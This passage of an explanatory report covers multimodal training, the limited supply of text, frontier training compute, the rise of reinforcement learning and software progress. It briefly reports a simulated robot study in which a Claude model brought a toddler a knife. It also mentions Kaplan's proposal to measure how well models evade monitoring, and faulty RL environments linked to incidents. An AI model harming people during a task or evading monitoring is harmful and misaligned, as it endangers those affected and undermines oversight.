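Developers can save tokens by using fewer frames or smaller images, but the model then loses detail. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) shrank every image to 224 × 224 pixels and split it into 14-pixel patches, which gives 256 tokens per image. A model can recognise a dog at that size but can't read the small print on a screenshot. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 32-pixel patches, which give the same 1,024 tokens for the example above, and shrank any image that needed more than 1,536 tokens.

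### Adding vision late or training on images from the start

Developers usually build a model that can process images by starting with a finished text model. They attach a vision encoder, a separate network already trained to turn images into useful lists of numbers, and continue training on images with text. This reuses expensive earlier work, and Wu and colleagues still called it the dominant method in July 2026. The alternative, native multimodal training, trains one model on text and images together from the start.

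Shukor and colleagues, most of them at Apple, tested whether a natively multimodal model benefits from a separate vision encoder. They trained 457 models entirely from scratch, with 0.3 to 4 billion active parameters. The standard training mix was 45% captioned images, 45% web documents containing both text and pictures, and 10% plain text. In early fusion, image patches went straight into the main model, while in late fusion a vision encoder processed them first. The team calculated training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens for early fusion, and added the same product for the encoder in late fusion.

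The two designs did about equally well. For both, loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.049, almost the same exponent as for text models. Early fusion had a small advantage at low compute, trained faster and used less memory. It also reached the same loss with fewer parameters, which makes a model cheaper to run. The fitted formula predicted the loss of a model with 8 billion parameters, which is larger than any model used in the fit but far below frontier size.

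Shukor and colleagues also compared native training with starting from a text model that had already trained on more than 2 trillion tokens. The native model caught up on captions after fewer than 100 billion multimodal tokens, but on mixed documents and plain text it could need up to a trillion. A developer that already has a good text model can therefore save a lot of training by reusing it, while one starting from scratch has less reason to train on text alone first.

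*Scaling Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) tested when to introduce images during training, giving every model a ready-made vision encoder and keeping the total amount of data fixed. Spreading the images over the whole run protected the model's text ability. Saving them for the end lowered the loss on image captions but raised the loss on text, because images then made up a large share of each batch.

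The damage to text was about the same at every model size, from 189 million to 3.5 billion parameters. The advantage on captions shrank with the square root of model size, so a model 100 times larger would have a tenth of the advantage if the trend continued. The lower caption loss also did not improve scores on vision benchmarks. These results favour mixing in images early when training large models.

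Learning to see does take some compute away from learning text. Wu and colleagues trained models on up to 250 billion text tokens, with up to 30 image-and-text tokens for every 100 of plain text. They then estimated how much more compute a model needs to predict text as well as one trained on text alone:

| Image-and-text tokens per 100 text tokens | Extra compute to match the text-only model |
|---|---|
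| 10 | 4.7% |
| 20 | 9.8% |
| 30 | 16.9% |

If training on the extra data did not improve text prediction at all, the figures would be 10%, 20% and 30%. Better text prediction therefore offsets roughly half of the compute used on the image data. On 16 text benchmarks, models trained on the same amount of text scored about the same with and without images, and the ones trained on images did better on spatial puzzles posed in words. At these proportions, adding images moderately increases the compute needed for pretraining. High-resolution video could increase it much more, because it could easily supply more tokens than all the text.

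### How well models see

Models now handle images well, but less dependably than text. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google team kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and to pass under the strictest scoring, a model must answer all four correctly on four tries each.

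The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and passed the strict test on 86% of the groups. People, who answered one question from each group, were right 91% of the time. So the best models are at least as accurate as a typical person on one attempt, but they still fail on questions where a person wouldn't expect them to.

Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. This is partly because 58% of the questions include an image. But models were also less accurate on the vision questions (83%) than on mathematics and symbol manipulation (98%), whereas vision was the easiest category for people.

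Longer reasoning helped Google's Gemini 4 Carbon much less with vision than with mathematics. When Kelly and colleagues raised the model's reasoning effort from low to high, its strict score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematics and symbol tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. The model reasons about what it has already taken from the image, so more reasoning probably can't correct an initial misreading.

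New models have improved much faster. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, had a strict vision score of 74%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90% less than three months later. Over a similar period, Anthropic's Claude Fable rose from 31% in version 5.1 to 62% in version 5.2. Neither company has said how much of the improvement came from more images in pretraining, better encoders or reinforcement learning.

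Other tests show how uneven the ability is. *HumanSightBench* (2026) covers 21 basic visual skills, and no model got more than 27.5% of its counting questions right. On 62% of those questions, every model failed. GPT-6 Astra did better than people on *FlowBench* (2026), which asks about the positions of objects. It correctly answered 94% of questions about which object is closer or further left, against 87% for people, and 86% of questions about whether objects lie within a given distance, against 71%. The people and the models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough.

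To control a robot, a model must act on what it sees. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) put language models in control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised a task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten scenes with new rooms, lighting and layouts.

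GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. The test can't distinguish poor vision from poor control of the robot, and some of the success comes from the models' skill at writing code.

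A model that misreads a scene can also behave unsafely despite its safety training. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) put Claude models in six everyday situations, described in text or acted out with a simulated robot. In text, the models nearly always behaved well. With the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The team designed the situations to bring out failures, so the results are weak evidence of how often they would happen in a home.

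### Has the text run out?

Frontier models have learned mainly from human-written text on the internet, and the supply is limited. In 2022, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of ML data?* forecast that models would use up the high-quality text before 2026, with a central estimate of 2024. Epoch AI has since revised that forecast.

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, raised the estimated stock of text to about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. They expected language models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. The estimate rose for two reasons. Carefully filtered web pages had turned out to be at least as useful as books and scientific papers, which made the stock of good text about five times larger. Developers could also train on the same text several times without much harm, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five.

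The date when the stock of text runs out depends heavily on how many tokens developers use per parameter. At about 20 tokens per parameter, the stock would be enough for a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which Villalobos and colleagues expected in 2028. But developers often use a much higher ratio. At five times that ratio, the text would last until 2027, and at 100 times, only until 2025.

Published figures don't show a model reaching the limit yet. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. Two of the larger disclosed datasets, both from 2025, have 36 trillion (Alibaba's Qwen 3) and 40 trillion (Meta's Llama 4 Scout). Forty trillion is about an eighth of the estimated stock, but that estimate includes the benefit of training on the same data more than once. There might be only 60 to 150 trillion different tokens, and 40 trillion would be between a quarter and two-thirds of them.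 Such datasets can also contain images or machine-written text, and the leading American companies don't say how much data they use.

So the most aggressive scenario, in which the text runs out by 2025, doesn't fit the public record. The main forecast can't be judged yet, because the period it covers has only just begun. Some researchers think the limit already matters. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes frontier pretraining as moving from "compute-bound" to "data-bound", meaning that a shortage of new text limits the next model more than a shortage of chips does.

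### Why mixture of experts needs more data

Villalobos and colleagues based their calculation on dense models, but most large models today are mixtures of experts. The 2025 essay *Slowdown After 2028* argues that mixture-of-experts models will reach the limit sooner.

The argument starts from the number of training tokens per active parameter that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. Call this ratio k. Since C = 6 × N × D and N = D/k, the data needed is

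D = √(C × k / 6)

Meta measured a k of about 40 for its dense model Llama 3. According to experiments that the essay cites, the best ratio is about three times higher when a model uses one in eight of its parameters for each token, and six times higher when it uses one in 32. That gives a k of 120 or 240. Because of the square root, a ratio six times higher means about 2.4 times as much data for the same compute:

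| Training compute | Dense (k = 40) | One in 8 active (k = 120) | One in 32 active (k = 240) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 163 trillion tokens | 283 trillion | 400 trillion |
| 5 × 10^28 FLOP | 577 trillion tokens | 1,000 trillion | 1,414 trillion |

Kimi K2 uses about one in 32 of its parameters for each token. A similar model trained with 4 × 10^27 FLOP, which the essay projected would be possible in 2026, would already need more data than the estimated stock. This may be because a mixture of experts has many more parameters in total, and each expert sees only a small part of the data.

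Shukor and colleagues found the same tendency in models that handle images. With ten times the compute, their dense models did best with about 3.4 times the parameters and 3 times the tokens. Their mixtures of experts did best with 2.3 times the active parameters and 4.5 times the tokens. They tested only one arrangement, with eight experts and one active per token, so the exact numbers may not carry over to models with hundreds of experts.

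A developer can, however, depart from the best ratio of model size to data by training a larger model on the text it has. The result is somewhat worse for the compute used, and the model costs more to run. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that this approach could bring gains equivalent to up to 100 times more compute before progress levelled off. The shortage of text would therefore reduce the returns from pretraining long before it stopped progress.

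### Repeating and rewriting text

The easiest response to a shortage of text is to train on the same text again. *Slowdown After 2028* relies on 2023 experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues, in which using data up to about five times worked nearly as well as training on the same total amount of new data. Further repeats, up to about 15, still helped somewhat. Llama 4 Scout's 40 trillion tokens would count as 200 trillion if used five times, half of what the sparsest model in the table needs for a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP. The larger run would need 100 trillion tokens repeated 14 times, which according to the essay probably wouldn't work well.

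A reader of the essay objected that the experiments used less than a trillion tokens. A dataset 40 times larger may already explain the same ideas in many different ways, so a second pass could teach the model less. This is plausible, but nobody in the discussion offered a test of it. In the essay's favour, training twice on the half of a dataset most similar to Wikipedia worked better in the same experiments than training once on the whole dataset. Developers can therefore repeat their best text more often than the rest.

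Synthetic data, which is text written by a model, is the other way to get more out of existing text. Much of it consists of real web pages that a model has rewritten as clear explanations or questions and answers. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) cites work in which such data made pretraining about three times faster, which also counts as an efficiency gain. If the model that writes the text is as large as the one being trained, writing adds about a third to the computation needed for each training token, or less if the developer uses the text more than once.

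Rewritten text works best when mixed with natural text. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) describes a study of more than a thousand small models. The best mixes contained about 30% rewritten text, and rewritten text alone did worse than natural text. In another study, synthetic mathematics data stopped helping after roughly 300 billion tokens.

In all three studies of this kind that the paper reviews, the model that wrote the text was stronger than the models trained on it. Some of the gain may have come from the stronger model's knowledge, and a developer training the best model in the world has no stronger one to use.

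Better methods may get around part of this. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* introduces SynPro, a system that keeps synthetic text close to real sources and adapts it to the model being trained. In its experiments, SynPro was worth 5.2 times as many new tokens as simple repetition, and three times as many as the best existing method of rewriting web pages. If that held at frontier scale, it would postpone the limit by only a year or two, because data requirements more than double each year when training compute grows fivefold. Developers also produce a different kind of data in reinforcement learning environments, where the text comes from the model's own attempts.

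### Can images and video replace text?

Images were never as scarce as text. Epoch AI forecast in 2022 that they would not run out until some time between 2030 and 2060. The more important question is how much a model learns from images that it would otherwise have learned from text.

Liew and colleagues measured how much plain text other kinds of data can replace. For predicting text, a token from a web document with pictures was worth 0.77 of a plain text token, and a token from a captioned image was worth 0.44. Training on a large share of captions also damaged the model's text ability, which collapsed when the later stage of training used only captions. For predicting captions, a text token was worth only about 0.01 of a caption token. Web documents with pictures are a fairly good substitute for plain text, but they don't add a wholly new source of data because they are also web pages.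 These rates come mostly from a model with 300 million parameters, and larger models may transfer more of what they learn between text and images.

Video is the largest potential source. At 61,000 tokens a minute, about 80 million hours would produce around 300 trillion tokens, as many as the entire stock of good text. But many of those tokens repeat what was in the previous frame. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that a second of video, like a single image, is worth about 30 tokens of text. On that assumption, the 80 million hours would be worth only about 9 trillion text tokens, but training on them would take as much computing power as training on 300 trillion.

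The figure of 30 is a guess, and it may understate the value of video for teaching models about movement and space, which robots will need to understand and which are hard to describe in text. But for the abilities that models now get from text, training on video instead seems to take much more compute. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that developers will train on video anyway once they have more compute than they can use on the available text.

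## How much computing power do frontier models take, and at which stage is it spent?

The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling about every 5.2 months. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold for the yearly growth. Over the whole period, compute has grown about 10,000-fold among the five models that used the most. Developers did this by using more chips at once, training for longer and buying faster chips. The cost of training has grown more slowly, about 3.5-fold a year, because chips now provide more computing power per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that computing power per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023, which is enough to explain the gap.

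The largest known training run is still Grok 4's. xAI released the model in July 2025, 28 months after GPT-4, and trained it with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 24 times as much as GPT-4 took. Training compute therefore grew a little under fourfold a year between the two models. If the largest run had grown fivefold a year after Grok 4, it would have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. No developer has reported a run that large, but most no longer publish the figures needed to identify one.

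The fivefold trend follows the models with the most training compute, which are often not the best ones. Most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

### Estimating what developers don't publish

When a developer discloses neither a model's size and data nor its chips and training time, Epoch AI can estimate its training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute is known. It then uses each curve to find the compute that would normally produce the new model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks. Newer training methods get better scores from the same compute, so the comparison includes only models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

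To check the method, Epoch AI applied it to models with known compute, leaving each one out of the fit in turn. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models, which include nearly all of today's frontier models, because a reasoning model's scores also depend on how long the model reasons before answering.

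Compute estimates sometimes rest only on a developer's remarks about cost. Epoch AI estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP to train, based on comments from Anthropic suggesting that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 also differ widely. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of large models puts it at about three times GPT-4's compute, while other analysts put its pretraining at ten times GPT-4's.

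Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in December 2026 that people often overestimate how much compute the company's models take. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP, and many took far less. Epoch AI had tentatively estimated that Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Either that estimate was too high or most of Anthropic's newer models took less compute than this older, weaker one.

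### How reinforcement learning caught up with pretraining

Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Reasoning models changed that ratio quickly:

| Model | Post-training compute as a share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|
| Typical language model before September 2024 | about 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% (RL only) |
| Grok 4 | about 100% (RL only, as xAI suggested) |
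| Composer 1.5 | more than 100% |

Khatri and colleagues' figure for R1-Zero compares 100,000 chip-hours of RL with about 2.7 million of pretraining. Counting chip-hours makes RL look larger than counting operations would, because chips spend much of an RL run generating attempts, which leaves them waiting for memory. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5–20% in RL. At the middle of both ranges, a chip performs half as many operations per hour in RL as in pretraining, and RL's share of R1-Zero's training compute falls from about 4% to about 2%.

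OpenAI has not published the share of training compute it spends on reinforcement learning (RL). But if RL took about 1% of o1's training compute, as Ord estimates, the tenfold increase for o3 brought it to roughly 10% of the pretraining amount. Epoch AI cites one estimate that post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months, so growth that fast could only be temporary.

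The clearest statement that RL has overtaken pretraining in compute comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that the company started from the same pretrained model as its first Composer, scaled RL 20 times further, and used more compute for post-training than had gone into pretraining. If nearly all of that post-training was RL, then RL for the first Composer had already used at least 5% as much compute as pretraining.

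RL can use more compute than a small pretraining run without being large by frontier standards. Cursor did not say which model Composer 1.5 started from, but it built the later Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Pretraining the original Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than 1% of Grok 4's total. Cursor and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) are now training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times more total compute, so Cursor has decided that it needs more pretraining as well as RL.

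### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

Each GPT generation before GPT-5 used about 100 times as much training compute as its predecessor. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, released that February.

Epoch AI's explanation is that post-training had become a much cheaper way to improve a model. It estimates that the new reasoning methods let developers cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. For example, if GPT-4.5 had cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, the new methods could have matched its performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. The tenfold figure is rough because it comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

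Epoch AI thinks OpenAI pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model, instead of applying the new methods to GPT-4.5, because of time constraints. Post-training requires many test runs, which take more time and compute on a larger model, as well as tasks and data that take time to prepare. OpenAI was short of time because Anthropic's models had consistently been better at programming and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch AI was unsure how much that mattered.

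Kourabi and Patel suggest another reason. They write that OpenAI has "now fixed their pretraining problems", which implies that the company had been having trouble with pretraining and was not just choosing the cheaper option. Both reasons could apply, because trouble with large pretraining runs would make post-training more attractive.

GPT-5's final training run took less compute than GPT-4.5's. But OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once the experiments are included. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra without saying how much compute it took.

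### Did pretraining stall?

Ord argued in 2025 that the growth of pretraining had stalled. He meant that developers were increasing pretraining compute by less than threefold a year instead of more than tenfold, and that each tenfold increase brought smaller practical benefits than before. GPT-4.5 was his main example, since OpenAI withdrew it soon after release. Grok 4 used even more compute and was not the best model either. Ord later clarified that he did not mean the scaling laws had failed, and the loss may well keep falling with more compute as they predict.

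Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributed the same facts to a pause while developers waited for chips. Another hundredfold increase after GPT-4 would have required roughly 10^27 FLOP or more. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, 10^27 FLOP would take about 325,000 H100s three months. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 386,000 at the end of 2024, and it also needed them for experiments and serving users. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that tying up half the company's chips for three months "would be pretty irresponsible".

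The old schedule would have been hard to keep in any case. Training a model with 100 times more compute every two years requires capacity to grow tenfold each year, which You considers unrealistic. If the interval is three years, capacity must grow about fivefold each year. Developers also had reason to wait, because reasoning methods were giving them similar gains for much less compute. You's forecast did not include a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027.

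The chip shortage explains why developers did not train larger models, but not why GPT-4.5 disappointed people. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* tests whether GPT-4.5 was worse than expected. It extrapolates from the benchmark scores of eight text-only Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months and which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Their training methods were presumably similar, so the differences in their scores should mostly reflect compute. By this estimate, GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 by at least as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute should bring.

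This weakly supports the view that scaling still worked. GPT-4.5 came out almost two years after GPT-4, so some of its improvement must have come from better methods rather than more compute. The comparison also depends on the tenfold figure, which is uncertain. Even a model that matches the trend can be a poor product if a smaller model with better post-training does more for less money, so Ord's point about practical value still holds, at least for 2025.

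### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss figures show

More direct evidence arrived on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published figures on the company's pretraining progress. Jakub Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) uses a measure called perplexity, which is another way to express the loss:

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a loss of 1.5 has a perplexity of about 4.5, which means its average uncertainty about the next token is equivalent to a choice between 4.5 equally likely tokens. Loss also measures how well a model could compress text. A token to which the model gives probability p can be stored in about −log₂ p bits, so a loss of 1.5 corresponds to about 2.2 bits per token. Better predictions allow text to be stored in fewer bits, which is why Pachocki calls pretraining the training of a compressor. He thinks most other methods only harness the intelligence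 that comes from pretraining.

OpenAI measured the perplexity of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed set of text from its own codebase that the models had not trained on. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster.

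Anthropic published its own loss curve two weeks later. The curve starts with the first Claude model in 2023 and includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than earlier models and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, on the company's overall measure of ability.

Pretraining is improving again, but the loss figures don't show why. A model's loss can fall because the developer used more compute, better data or a more efficient design. OpenAI's test set is also made of code, so training on more code could lower the loss without a similar improvement on other text. The steeper line is based on only 13 models over about four years.

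Going by McCandlish's figures, much of the improvement at Anthropic seems to have come from something other than larger training runs. Most of the 2026 Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, which is only about five times GPT-4's compute. If training compute had grown fivefold each year since GPT-4, it would have reached nearly 300 times GPT-4's by September 2026. Anthropic's models still fit Ord's claim, which was about what developers gain by adding chips and excluded gains from better methods.

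OpenAI may be different. It had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a run of 10^27 FLOP would have taken less than a fifth of them for three months. Its loss began to fall faster soon after that expansion, as expected if a shortage of chips had caused the earlier slowdown. But the timing would look the same if OpenAI had fixed its pretraining methods. The two explanations can't be separated without knowing how much compute was used for each of the 13 models.

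Counting only the final training run may also leave out compute that contributed to the model's performance. A developer can train a large model, use it to generate training data, and then release a smaller model trained on that data. Epoch AI points out that it isn't obvious whether the large model's compute should count towards the smaller model's total.

### Perplexity as a limit on AI development

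Pachocki published the figures as part of a proposal to slow AI development when safety work falls behind. Developers would agree on common limits, defined by perplexity and other measurements, and would not pass a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Perplexity has an advantage over training compute because it also falls when developers find more efficient methods. A training compute cap of 10^26 FLOP, for example, would not have stopped most of the Claude models of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considered perplexity a good candidate for one measure of progress and thanked OpenAI for releasing the data, which was somewhat against its own interests.

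Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the company's reply on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan, first author on the 2020 scaling laws paper, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it as a limit mainly because it doesn't reflect anything a model learns in RL.

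Kaplan supported this with OpenAI's own models, scored on Anthropic's internal index of ability. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the numbers:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. The numbers also show roughly what each stage of training contributed in that period. GPT-4.5, which had much more pretraining than GPT-4o, scored 10 points higher. OpenAI's o1 scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o with almost no change in loss, so nearly all of that gain must have come from later training and longer thinking.

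Kaplan also thinks the measure would be easy to cheat. A developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the finished model stayed just as capable. And if a limit applied only to pretraining, companies would put more compute into RL, which he believes carries a greater risk of teaching models unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

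Kaplan suggests tracking three more measures alongside loss: how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. These would cover RL, but they are harder to compare between companies than a single loss figure on a fixed text. His examples show that loss and ability can diverge by a large margin, but they come from a period when RL was growing unusually fast, so they may overstate how often this will happen in future.

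### Final runs and experiments

The final training run is only a small part of the work that produces a model. Developers also test ideas at different scales, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimated how OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, split their spending between final training runs and this other work. MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their spending when they went public in January 2026.

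To find the cost of the final runs, they converted each model's training compute into money:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The peak speed is in operations per second, and multiplying by 3,600 converts it to operations per hour. For Kimi K2's 3 × 10^24 FLOP on H800 chips, at 25% utilisation and $2.25 per chip-hour, the formula gives about 3.4 million chip-hours and $7.6 million. Since companies pay for training some time before a release, Denain and Wu compared each period of spending with the models released one quarter later.

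| Company | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (Q4 2024 to Q3 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (second half of 2024 to first half of 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

Three companies are too few to show whether companies behind the frontier spend a larger share on final runs. They might, because they can copy what has worked for others and skip many experiments. MiniMax fits this idea, but Z.ai doesn't. Much of MiniMax's higher share comes from Hailuo 02, a video model that may have cost $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to 12.2%, though this is a little too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo.

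These are shares of spending, not of calculations. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, because researchers wait between runs, fix errors and restart failed jobs. Final runs therefore make up a larger share of calculations than of spending. But at OpenAI, their 10% share of spending is far enough below 50% that experiments and other research probably still account for most of the calculations.

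This is one reason estimates of a model's training compute are a poor guide to the cost of matching or surpassing it. A competitor that already knows which methods work can repeat the final run for a fraction of the original cost, but a company developing the next model also has to pay to test ideas that fail.

### How much compute each developer has

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its total computing capacity over several years, measured in electrical power. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures to H100-equivalents, which rose from 103,000 to 1.7 million, about 17-fold in two years. Power grew only 9.5-fold, so each watt provided about 1.8 times as much computing at the end of 2025 as it had two years earlier.

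For the other developers, Epoch AI combined power figures with financial filings, analysts' reports and its own study of data centres. Its estimates for December 2025 cover chips used for research, training and serving users:

| Developer | H100-equivalents, central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
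| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind are too close to rank with confidence. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies own far more chips than the AI labs use, and outsiders can't see how many the labs get. Companies also rent capacity to one another. For example, SpaceX now rents some of its data centres to Anthropic and Google.

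In 2025 OpenAI used roughly half of its compute for research and training, and the other half for serving users. Research and training had taken a larger share in 2024. If final training runs still made up about a tenth of the research and training half, they used around 5% of OpenAI's total compute in 2025.

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. In the third quarter alone, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anthropic's spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

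Anthropic's final training runs can account for very little of that bill. A run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation takes about 70 million H100-hours, which would cost $105 million to $210 million at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. That is 1–2% of what the company spent on compute in that quarter.

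## How fast do better algorithms and data cut the computing power needed?

Developers need much less training compute to reach a given level of ability than they did a few years ago, an improvement researchers call software progress. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on the exam-like questions of MMLU. By most estimates, the compute needed for a fixed ability falls several-fold a year, but estimates of the rate and its causes vary widely.

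### A shift of the curve

With the same methods and data, more training compute gives a model more ability. Better methods or data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If a developer once needed 10^25 FLOP to reach some score and now needs 2 × 10^24, the efficiency gain is fivefold.

The developer can also keep using 10^25 FLOP and get a better model, one that would have taken 5 × 10^25 FLOP with the old methods. That larger figure is the effective compute:

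effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

A single number can describe the gain only if the old and new curves are parallel. If the new curve is steeper, the gain grows with compute.

Software progress here means reducing the computing power needed for training. The price of using a model also falls quickly, but it depends on chips and profit margins as well as software.

### Drawing a line through the cheapest models

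The simplest way to estimate the rate of software progress is to pick a level of ability, such as a certain benchmark score, and find each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The rate is the slope of a line fitted through a plot of these models' compute against their release dates.

In December 2025, one analysis drew trend lines for the compute needed to reach each of twelve levels of a combined benchmark score, using models released since 2023. The median was a 16-fold fall in compute per year, and an average that gave more weight to the better-supported lines was almost 60-fold. But each line was based on only two to eight models, and the rates ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year.

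*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* shows how a line through so few points can mislead. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. But xAI used an unusually large amount of compute for Grok 4, so treating the difference as one month's progress would give a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, a year.

A comparison of two models from the same company is more believable. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on benchmarks, with about a tenth of the training compute. That is equivalent to about a 40-fold reduction a year. However, the newer model reasoned at length before answering, so it replaced some training compute with compute used for each answer.

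Lines of this kind measure how fast other developers catch up with an ability that already exists. Catching up is easier than being first, because followers know the goal is reachable, can copy published methods and can train on the leader's output. The rate therefore reflects how quickly abilities spread more than how quickly the best models improve.

### Fitting a formula to many models

The other way is to fit one formula to a large set of models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well they predicted Wikipedia articles and a standard collection of news text. The team started from the 2022 scaling law behind Chinchilla, dropped the constant for unavoidable loss, which its data could not pin down, and added a term for time:

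L = A/(N × e^(at))^α + B/(D × e^(bt))^β

L, N and D again stand for loss, parameters and training tokens, and t is the time in years since a reference date. The constants a and b are the rates at which better methods make each parameter and each token more effective. A model from a later year therefore performs like an older model with more parameters and training data. Since training compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the rate a + b, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(a + b) years.

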